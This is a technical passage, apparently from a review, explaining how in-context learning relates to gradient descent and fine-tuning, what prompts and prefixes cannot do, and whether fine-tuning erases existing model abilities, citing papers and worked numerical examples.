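One step is enough here only because the two example inputs are at right angles and have length 1. If the second example were (1, 1) → 5, which follows the same rule, one step would produce the weights (7, 5) and a prediction of 12 for the same query. No single step from zero weights, whatever its size, would fit both examples.

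*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this construction and also covered starting weights other than zero. In the general version, each layer subtracts from every *y* the part that the latest step accounts for, and the next layer works on what remains. Ten layers can then carry out ten steps.

They also tested whether training finds this solution by training one linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. The layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of a single gradient step with the best step size for such problems. The learned matrices also matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and a layer that averaged the two sets had the same loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that on standard regression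 data, a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step.

In these experiments, each token contained both an input and its answer, but in a language model's prompt the two occupy separate positions. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model learned to combine each input with its answer in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. The model needed softmax to learn this, whereas a purely linear model had been sufficient before. The first layer plays much the same role as the previous-token head that an induction head depends on.

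### The wider claim

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that an ordinary transformer, which uses softmax attention, could carry out gradient descent or ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) if it had suitable weights. They then trained transformers of different depths on regression problems and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods.

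One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest possible squared error. The researchers could also recover the sum of y_i x_i from a trained model's activations starting around layer 7, and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. A regression algorithm would compute them in the same order.

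Both groups trained their models specifically to do regression from examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about language models trained on ordinary text. If we drop the softmax, attention to the examples adds one term to what the model computes from the question alone, and we can write that term as a change to a matrix:

output = (W_0 + sum over i of value_i key_iᵀ) × query

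Here W_0 is the effect of the question's own tokens, and the sum runs over the examples' tokens. Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weight matrix by a sum of the same form, with an error signal in place of each value. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The resemblance is weaker than the name suggests. An error signal depends on the difference between a prediction and the right answer, but a value vector is a learned matrix times the token's vector, and it need not encode an error. It does in von Oswald's construction because the researchers chose matrices that produce one.

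Dai and colleagues supported the claim with experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks. They compared prompting with one pass of fine-tuning that used the same examples in the same order and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. This overlap is less impressive because prompting was highly accurate in general. On one sentiment task, the smaller model's overlap was 92%, but prompting got 93% of all the questions right. The overlap may still reflect some real similarity, because the plain model had failed the questions that fine-tuning corrected, so they were probably harder than average.

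The researchers also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of the attention layers. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 would mean identical directions and random changes scored about 0. The two methods evidently push the activations in somewhat related directions, but they might do that without sharing an algorithm, since both raise the probability of the right labels.

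### Tests on pretrained models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims that earlier work tended to merge: that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, and that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so. The constructions and the regression experiments establish the first claim, but the first doesn't imply the second.

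The constructed weights differ greatly from those of real models. More than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero with vectors of the size used in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, while the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides the step size by the number of examples but doesn't specify how the model would obtain that number. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's in-context accuracy stayed about the same during part of pretraining while its weights kept changing. So if pretrained models do carry out gradient descent, many different sets of weights must be able to do it.

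Their best-known objection is that learning from a prompt can't be equivalent to ordinary gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference, but shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes the answer.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that the mismatch disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. This answers the logical objection, because each step then starts from weights that depend on the earlier examples, but it doesn't settle the empirical question. Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and found that LLaMA-7B's predictions varied significantly more across the orders with prompting than with either of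 two common sequential training methods.

They also directly compared the output probabilities after prompting with those after fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes. Some training runs updated the whole model, and others updated only one layer's value matrix, where earlier work suggested an inner regression model might be located. The ten most probable tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between prompts with the same examples in different orders.

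This evidence is strong against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker against the claim that prompting trains a small model inside it. Nobody knows which weights would make up the inner model, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every possibility. Their measure of overlap is also strict, since most pairs of models fine-tuned with different training settings had little overlap.

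More constructions have appeared since. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) show that when a prompt contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, attention can weight each attempt by its score, much as reinforcement learning fine-tuning does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so this construction, like the earlier ones, mainly shows what a transformer could do.

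### A faster method than gradient descent

Even in regression, where the gradient-descent account works best, deep transformers do better than plain gradient descent. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights. A second-order method also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, so it can reach the minimum in far fewer steps.

The least-squares solution is S⁻¹ times the sum of y_i x_i, where S is a matrix that summarises how the inputs vary together. The difficult part is inverting S. Iterative Newton's method starts from a rough guess M and repeatedly improves it:

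new M = 2M − M S M

In one dimension S is just a number, and 1 − SM measures how far M is from the true inverse. Each update squares this error:

1 − S(2M − MSM) = (1 − SM)²

If the error starts at 0.9, six updates reduce it to 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001. Gradient descent that starts with an error of 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 at every step takes 64 steps to reach the same error.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression problems with 20 input numbers and up to 40 examples. They then kept its weights fixed and trained a separate readout for each layer to show what the model would predict at that depth. Each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton updates. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match successive layers,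 and matching the improvement from some single layers took hundreds of steps.

The difference was clearest when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. In one such test, gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer finished within its 12 layers, and its predictions matched those that Newton's method reached after 21 updates.

Another second-order method fitted the model about as well as Newton's method, so Fu and colleagues don't claim that the model runs Newton's method itself. They prove that a transformer could carry out one Newton update per layer, with eight additional layers for setup and readout. The trained model made about three updates' worth of progress per layer, so it must be using something more efficient than their construction. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang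 and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, models with several layers also beat the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that transforms the inputs at every step to correct for curvature. Fu and colleagues note later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. Transformers trained on regression therefore seem to learn an iterative method for minimising squared error, and whether to call it gradient descent depends on how broadly we use the term.

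### An exact identity

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any single question, a change to the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt. The proof doesn't rely on linear attention or specially trained models.

Take one layer of a transformer, and let W be the first matrix of its feed-forward block. Let A(x) be the vector that the attention part passes to W when the model sees only the question *x*, and A(C, x) the vector when a prompt C comes first. The prompt's effect is the difference, ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x). The layer without the prompt behaves like the layer with it if we add this to W:

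ΔW = W ΔA A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

The proof takes one line, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W ΔA = W A(C, x)

ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of nonzero change, however long the prompt is. Among all the matrices that satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. In most real models, the attention output also reaches the next layer directly through the residual stream, so the full identity also adds ΔA to the block's output.

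ΔW depends on the question, as a small example shows. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, A(x) is (1, 0), and the prompt shifts it to (1, 2). Then ΔA is (0, 2), and adding ΔW to W gives a matrix that adds twice a vector's first entry to its second, turning (1, 0) into (1, 2). Now suppose the vector for another question is (0, 1), and the same prompt shifts it to (1, 1). The first ΔW has no effect on (0, 1) because that vector's first entry is zero. This question needs a different ΔW, which adds the second entry to the first.

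The change is also temporary. Each new token has its own ΔW, and without the prompt, both ΔA and ΔW are zero. The computer never calculates ΔW when it runs the model, and W is the same before, during and after the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one change that stays in place for every later question.

Dherin and colleagues then add the prompt's tokens one at a time and write the successive changes in ΔW as steps of gradient descent. They concede that the gradient form is mostly a matter of algebra. For any change G to a matrix, we can write down a loss whose gradient produces G, so any sequence of changes can be written this way, whether or not the loss measures errors on a task. The identity holds even for a model with random weights, which can't learn anything from a prompt, so it can't by itself explain why a trained model learns from one.

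Their better evidence for learning comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, in which they compared the implied weight changes with ordinary gradient-descent fine-tuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. This supports the gradient-descent account for regression, where the case for it was already strong.

Later papers extend the identity to larger and more modern models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers every token position and layer, but leaves models trained on language to future work. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues derive versions for Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other common designs. They asked a one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather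 forecast for Mars, as told by a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new weights for every token. With high-precision arithmetic, the altered model produced the same sentence as before. With the lower precision common in practice, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable formula raised this to 100%.

Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many other weight changes would have worked, and that the equivalence does not show that a transformer runs this procedure. The equivalence is best understood as two descriptions of one computation. It helps explain why a prompt can affect a model as much as a weight change can, but not how the prompt's effects come to be useful.

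### How prompting can still beat training

If prompting and fine-tuning were the same algorithm applied to the same examples, they should score about the same. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, prompting won 11 of 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. These are the results in percent for the larger model:

| Task | Question alone | After fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
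| Sentiment, two labels (SST2) | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST5) | 35.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| Sentiment of reviews (MR) | 60.9 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| Objective or subjective (Subj) | 75.2 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| News topic (AGNews) | 39.8 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| Inference (CB) | 42.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |

Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. The researchers drew seven random sets of up to 32 examples, kept the set that worked best in the prompt, and used it for fine-tuning too. They tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning but made only one pass over the data. However, prompting also tended to do better in experiments by Shen and colleagues, who fine-tuned for up to 200 passes. There are four possible explanations in the literature for the remaining gap.

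One possible explanation is speed. If a transformer's layers converge as fast as a second-order method, a prompt may get further in a single forward pass than fine-tuning does in a short run, which could account for some of the gap in the table. Speed can't explain why fine-tuning does worse even after it has converged, because on a regression problem with a single best solution, a slow method eventually reaches the same answer as a fast one. Shen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models had converged, attribute the low scores to overfitting.

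Learned features are another possible explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an attention layer placed after a feed-forward block can fit a linear model to the block's output instead of the raw input. They tested this on sine waves, which no linear model of the raw input can fit. The transformer did as well as a neural network that had been trained to adapt to new waves with one gradient step on its output layer.

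A language model might do something similar with a film review. By the middle layers, the review's vector probably already encodes whether the review is favourable, so a few examples are enough to connect that feature to the labels. However, fine-tuning starts from the same features, so having them can't be the whole advantage. The difference may lie in how much each method adjusts. An inner linear model has few numbers to set, and eight examples can go a long way towards setting them. Fine-tuning all 7 billion weights of LLaMA on eight examples leaves almost everything undetermined and can damage the features themselves. Shen and colleagues found that more data helped fine-tuning a great deal:

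| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Fine-tuning on 512 examples did about as well as prompting with far fewer. One suggested explanation is that the prompted model recognises the task from the examples and uses what it has already learned about it.

The rank-one identity suggests that a third explanation is that a prompt in effect gives the model different weights for every question, whereas fine-tuning has to find one set that works for all of them. This fits the results on reversed facts, where a model could use a statement in either direction when it was in the prompt but not after training on it. But the dependence on the question may matter less than the identity suggests. With linear attention, the examples act on every query through the same fixed matrix,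 and ΔW varies with the query only because of how the identity is written. Dherin and colleagues also replaced the separate changes with a single one, fitted to as many as 100 questions about the same prompt, and its accuracy on new questions approached that of the full prompt. They did this only with a one-layer model on linear regression, where a single set of weights is known to be enough. In language models, attention can pick out different parts of a long prompt for different questions, so a single change may lose much more.

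The best-supported explanation is that pretraining tunes how a model learns from a prompt. Gradient descent needs a starting point, a step size and a rule for choosing between solutions that fit the data equally well. In fine-tuning, a person sets most of these with little knowledge of the task, whereas training a transformer on many regression problems sets all of them to suit such problems.

Suppose the only example is (1, 0) → 2 and the query is (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero can change only the first weight, however many steps it takes, because the second input is 0. It ends with the weights (2, 0) and predicts 2. A transformer trained only on problems where the two weights are equal could instead learn to infer the weights (2, 2) and predict 4.

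Akyürek and colleagues found this kind of tuning in their trained models. When they added noise to the answers, the models' predictions matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that level of noise. This is one reason some researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference instead of optimisation. Von Oswald and colleagues tested the same explanation by tuning explicit gradient descent instead. They used 10,000 training problems to choose the best step size, and gradient descent then performed no better or worse than the one-layer transformer. In that simple case, tuning explains any advantage prompting could have over a badly chosen training step.

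No one has tested a language model in the equivalent way, by fine-tuning it with a starting point and an update rule optimised over many text tasks. The regression results also show a drawback of relying on tuning from earlier training. When von Oswald and colleagues tested the transformer on inputs from a wider range than in training, its error rose quickly because its built-in step size was too large. Gradient descent with the same step size failed in the same way, but a person running it could have chosen a smaller one.

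## What can prompts never do that changing the weights can?

A prompt placed before a question can't change how the first attention layer divides attention among the question's own tokens. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) derived this limit and argued that prompts can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but may be unable to teach a model new ones.

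Their analysis covers prefix-tuning, which places adjustable vectors before the question's vectors in every layer. Soft prompts add vectors only at the input, so a soft or hard prompt of the same length can't do anything that a prefix can't.

### A prefix in one attention layer

Softmax takes the exponential of each attention score and divides it by the total. A prefix of one vector adds a term to the total but leaves the other exponentials as they were. If the prefix receives a share *a* of the attention, every other share shrinks by the same factor:

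new share of token j = (1 − a) × old share of token j

These shares weight the value vectors, so the head's output becomes:

new output = a × (the prefix's value) + (1 − a) × (old output)

Suppose that at the word "tomato", a head gives 50% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "bowl" and 20% to "tomato" itself. If a prefix receives 40% of the attention, the three shares become 30%, 18% and 12%. "Salad" still gets two and a half times as much as "tomato". No prefix can change that ratio, but fine-tuning could reverse the ranking.

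The prefix's value is the same for every question, and only *a* varies. A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors, and the mixture can depend on the question. But Petrov and colleagues found that the mixture varied little with trained prefixes, because heads divided their attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

The equations assume that the question's vectors are the same with and without the prefix, which is always true in the first layer. The researchers confirmed the result in LLaMA's first layer. They left open whether a prompt placed after the question can do more, since the prompt's vectors in later layers would then depend on the question.

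### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained on number tasks. One model, with one layer and one attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

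A second model was pretrained equally often on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. Tuning a prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The attention layer's outputs formed a different cluster for each task's prefix. A nearly constant shift in those outputs was enough to select a task, much as a function vector does in a language model.

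The researchers then tested a 40-layer model, pretrained on the same four tasks, on two new ones. With a ten-vector prefix, it reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which combines two of the pretraining tasks. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with the count of how often it occurs in the list. A transformer with two layers and two heads can do this counting task exactly, so the task isn't inherently hard.

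In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%. That number therefore doesn't explain the prefix's failure. Frozen query and key matrices can't be the whole reason either, because the adapter changed only the feed-forward blocks and left those matrices frozen too. Changing a feed-forward block and adding a prefix both alter the vectors that later layers attend to, but the prefix evidently does so in a less useful way.

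In a 2023 draft, Petrov and colleagues called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning". In the published version, they changed this to "potentially less expressive", which fits the evidence better because most of it comes from toy models.

### What more layers add

In a deeper model, a prefix in the first layer changes the vectors that reach the second, and so can change the second layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let *m* be the prefix's value, t_i the first layer's old output at position *i*, a_i the share of attention that position *i* gives the prefix, and H the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's score between positions *i* and *j*, before softmax, is proportional to:

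a_i a_j (m · H m)
+ (1 − a_i) a_j (t_i · H m)
+ a_i (1 − a_j) (m · H t_j)
+ (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) (t_i · H t_j)

The last line is the old score, scaled down. Each middle line compares only one position's content with the fixed vector *m*, so a prefix could make the second layer attend more to large numbers in general. It can't introduce a new rule for comparing two positions, such as attending to numbers equal to the current one, which the counting task needs. Fine-tuning can introduce such a rule because it can change H.

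This argument is weaker for real models, which may have dozens of layers and use feed-forward blocks to transform the vectors between attention layers. For deep models, Petrov and colleagues gave only an extreme example, in which a feed-forward block erases all information about the input and no prefix can restore it. They did not prove a general limit.

### Transformers built to be prompted

With suitable weights, a transformer can compute almost any function when given the right prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that for any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate any function on sequences when given the right soft prompt, as long as the function doesn't change too steeply. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, built one transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right hard prompt.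 The prompt is a program made of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or 1, and jumping to another instruction. The transformer executes the program and records each operation in a chain of thought, which the construction needs in order to work.

A soft prompt can make even an attention layer with random weights approximate a function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, start from a classical way of estimating a function, which averages its known values at nearby points and gives closer points more weight. Softmax attention also computes a weighted average, and they show how to choose soft-prompt vectors, one for each known point, so that a single untrained layer gives almost the same estimate. By their formula, however, halving the error bound for the smoothest functions they consider takes about 4 times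 as many vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and 64 times as many if they vary in ten.

These results are compatible with the limit on attention. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the question is a single token, so there is no pattern of attention among the question's tokens to change. The network only looks up the function's known values in the prompt, so the prompt supplies information rather than bringing out a latent ability.

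The constructions also don't show that pretraining produces weights like these. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate that one published construction would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two short input–output pairs. They also prove that the number of such pairs any transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that proving a suitable prefix exists doesn't show that training could find it.

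### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar limit through probability theory, without relying on the details of attention. Their ideal predictor averages over the tasks in its training mixture:

P(next token | text) = sum over tasks of P(task | text) × P(next token | task, text)

A prompt is part of the text, so it changes the probability of each task but doesn't add new tasks. A task with zero probability after pretraining keeps zero probability under any prompt.

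Their experiments use coins. In pretraining, each sequence of 100 flips comes from a new coin, and every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best possible predictor then follows Laplace's rule:

P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Suppose the target task is to predict flips of a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt with one head in eight flips, the predictor gives heads a probability of 2/10, which is correct. But it keeps learning from later flips, so if the next three are heads, its prediction rises to 5/13, or 0.38, although the coin hasn't changed. A prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips also gives 0.2, and three more heads would barely change that. With a long enough prompt, the predictor can therefore imitate any single coin as closely as we like.

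Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the 80% coin is about a million times as likely as the other, so the ideal prediction is about 0.8. The unprompted predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because it also allows for coins that land heads even more often.

No prompt corrects this completely. The ideal prediction for the first flip is 0.5, and Laplace's rule gives 0.5 only if the prompt has equal numbers of heads and tails. If the first flip is heads, the ideal prediction for the second is 0.68. Laplace's rule gives 0.67 without a prompt, 0.60 after a prompt of one head and one tail, and less after longer balanced prompts. This happens because balanced flips are evidence for a fair coin, but the ideal predictor for this task must still assign equal probability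 to two unfair coins after the prompt.

### Which methods reached the optimum

Genewein and colleagues compared several tuning methods on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network without attention. The prompts and prefixes were six positions long:

| Starting network | Target | Prompts and prefixes | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | One coin | Only the soft prompt reached the optimum | Most methods did very well |
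| Pretrained | Two coins | None reached the optimum | Full fine-tuning did, as did LoRA on the transformer and two methods on the LSTM that adjusted only its input or output layers |
| Untrained transformer | Two coins | The soft prompt came close | LoRA was very effective |

For the single coin, the researchers tried all 64 possible hard prompts. None was perfect, because under Laplace's rule one head in six flips gives a 0.25 probability of heads (2/8), and no heads gives 0.125. Six flips are also too few to hold the prediction steady. The soft prompt avoided these problems by putting the network into a state that no sequence of flips produces. The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover such states, but soft prompts still failed on the two-coin task, even with 25 vectors instead of six.

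A soft prompt made the untrained transformer predict coin flips fairly well, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. The transformer had learned nothing about coins, so the information must have come from the tuned vectors. A soft prompt's success is therefore weaker evidence of a latent ability than the success of a short typed prompt.

The Bayesian limits also have exceptions. Suppose 99% of the coins in pretraining are fair and 1% always land tails. After six tails, the predictor gives the fair coin a probability of about 61% and the other coin 39%, so this unusual prompt makes it less certain which coin is being flipped. Genewein and colleagues also show that an ideal predictor trained on the outputs of all computer programs could approximate any computable task after a suitable prompt, though the prompt might have to be extremely long. The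 researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to say which tasks are new to a large language model, because its training data contains so many tasks, including text that describes other tasks.

### Finding the right words

Even if a good hard prompt exists, it may be infeasible to find. A ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^45 possible versions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Their proof turns a type of logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is hard even for a single question and answer. But the proof uses specially built transformers, and good prompts may be much easier to find for real ones.

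Yu and colleagues also prove limits on very short and very long prompts:

- If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, its effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. The prompt may strongly affect the beginning of an answer, but its influence fades.
- If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the transformer responds in almost the same way to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. The prompt then determines the answer almost regardless of what the question asks.

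Prompts can avoid both problems if their length is proportional to the answer's, at least in some transformers. The theorems don't establish how long is too long for a given model. Gemini could answer questions about particular celebrities with a large dataset in its prompt, so the prompt was still short enough for the question to affect the answer.

A prompt that works on a few examples may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 890,000 examples to ensure with 95% confidence that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the rate on the examples. Because this guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

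### Combining skills from examples

The tuned prefix in Petrov and colleagues' experiment got the model to combine sorting with adding one. Ordinary examples get models to combine skills less reliably. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using nine tasks that each combine two simpler ones. In one task, an asterisk means "give the opposites" and a hash sign means "swap the words", so "* Rich Humble #" should produce "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each simple task and, in most cases, of the combination.

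More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. Models often performed only one of the two operations, and they were more likely to perform a given operation when the prompt contained more examples of it.

One explanation, from the Bayesian account, is that each example of swapping is evidence that swapping is the whole task rather than half of it. Writing out the steps in the combined examples did not reliably solve the problem, because the models could match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined one with a step missing, and marking the gap with a special symbol. The models could evidently combine the skills better than they did with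 the original prompts.

### Tasks outside the training mixture

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between a familiar task with an unfamiliar instruction and a new task. Examples can overcome an unfamiliar instruction. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. Its answers were unstable at first but became steadier as it saw more examples. When the wrong sign changed from one example to the next, its answers remained erratic even with nearly 50 examples.

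Accuracy depends on how clearly the examples identify the task. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean either the capital or the largest city, but "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out the capital. In a similar test that asked for a sport associated with each country, Qwen3-235B scored 20% with eight ambiguous examples and 60% with eight that clearly pointed to one rule.

In the Bayesian account, more examples can't help if the task has zero prior probability. But the model may still be able to do the task as a series of familiar steps. For example, a plan for adding seven-digit numbers might use six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten. The total error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so a plan with ten steps that each fail 1% of the time fails at most 10% of the time. However, a single unreliable step can make the final answer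 wrong.

Tong and colleagues tested two such plans on Llama-3.2-3B. The model carried out the plan made of familiar operations more steadily. The other plan included seven-digit additions that the model couldn't do reliably, and the model did worse with it than when asked for the answer directly. This is limited evidence for what prompting can do, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the familiar operations and supplied both plans. It does show why it is hard to classify a task as new, since a task can be new as a whole but consist entirely of familiar parts. Carrying out the plan also requires writing out steps, which gives the model more computation and a different task at each step.

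### Why the more expressive method can still lose

Suppose two testers can both prompt the same model, with the same number of tokens for each question, but only the second can also change its weights. The second tester can do everything the first can by leaving the weights alone. The sorting and two-coin experiments show that changing the weights can sometimes achieve more.

Weights can hold far more information than a prompt. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, while 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each hold 112 billion. So when prompting beats fine-tuning with the same number of tokens, some setting of the weights would also produce the better behaviour, and the cause must be the training data, the optimisation or the search for good settings. If the numbers of tokens differ, the extra computation could also be a cause.

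For example, fine-tuning failed on the celebrity facts because the training text didn't include them in reverse, and LLaMA-7B did poorly after training on eight examples, probably because it overfit.

Prefixes can also beat fine-tuning when both use the same examples. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compared prefixes, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, training each on worked reasoning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the prefix scored 41.9% and beat both kinds of fine-tuning. On competition mathematics, the prefix stayed at the original model's score of about 13%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 10%. Full fine-tuning could have matched the prefix in principle, but training did not find weights that did. The researchers report that fine-tuning tends to overfit when data are limited.

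The comparison with LoRA is different because an adapter can make only low-rank changes. Gupta and colleagues prove that a prefix can sometimes do what such an adapter can't. An adapter on the key and value matrices acts on the question's vectors, while a prefix adds new vectors that can point in any direction. Petrov and colleagues found the opposite on the counting task, where the adapter worked and the prefix failed, so neither method is always more expressive than the other.

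An adapter can also fall short of full fine-tuning. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), full fine-tuning taught models multi-step procedures better than LoRA in all three subject areas tested. In one model, even the best adapter of the largest size tested could have reproduced only 42.5% of the full weight change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But limited capacity may not be the only cause. On the travel tasks, larger adapters scored lower on task success than smaller ones (3.10 versus 3.69), which suggests that training them was also a problem.

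## What does fine-tuning do to abilities a model already has?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if one prompt fails to bring out an ability, the ability is still there. Fine-tuning is riskier because the weight changes that improve one task may disturb other abilities. If a fine-tuned model fails at something it could do before, the training may have erased the ability or only stopped the model from using it. Experiments that can distinguish these two cases mostly find that the ability survives, at least for a while.

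### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024). In one version, 99.9% of the counting problems in pretraining involved counting the a's in a string, and the rest involved counting the b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. A model could get every fine-tuning example right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

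The models appear to have learned this shortcut. They did well on new strings with the same regularity and poorly on strings without it, and their accuracy at counting a's dropped sharply. But the original ability was still there. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' accuracy on a's and made them worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small part added by fine-tuning a "wrapper."

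When the fine-tuned models were trained to count a's again, the old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been reasonably common in pretraining. With rare b's and the one-more-b shortcut, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500, so in the harder case the surviving ability reduced the training needed by only about a third.

The wrapper finding doesn't depend on how a model acquired its ability. Jain and colleagues used a tool called Tracr to convert a program for counting a's into transformer weights, so they knew exactly how the model worked before fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned it to count b's, its attention heads still mostly attended to the a's. This changed only when the learning rate was higher and the training strings lacked the shortcut.

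In a more realistic test, the researchers took small language models that could write stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them not to. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share rose to 56%. A comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. It had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

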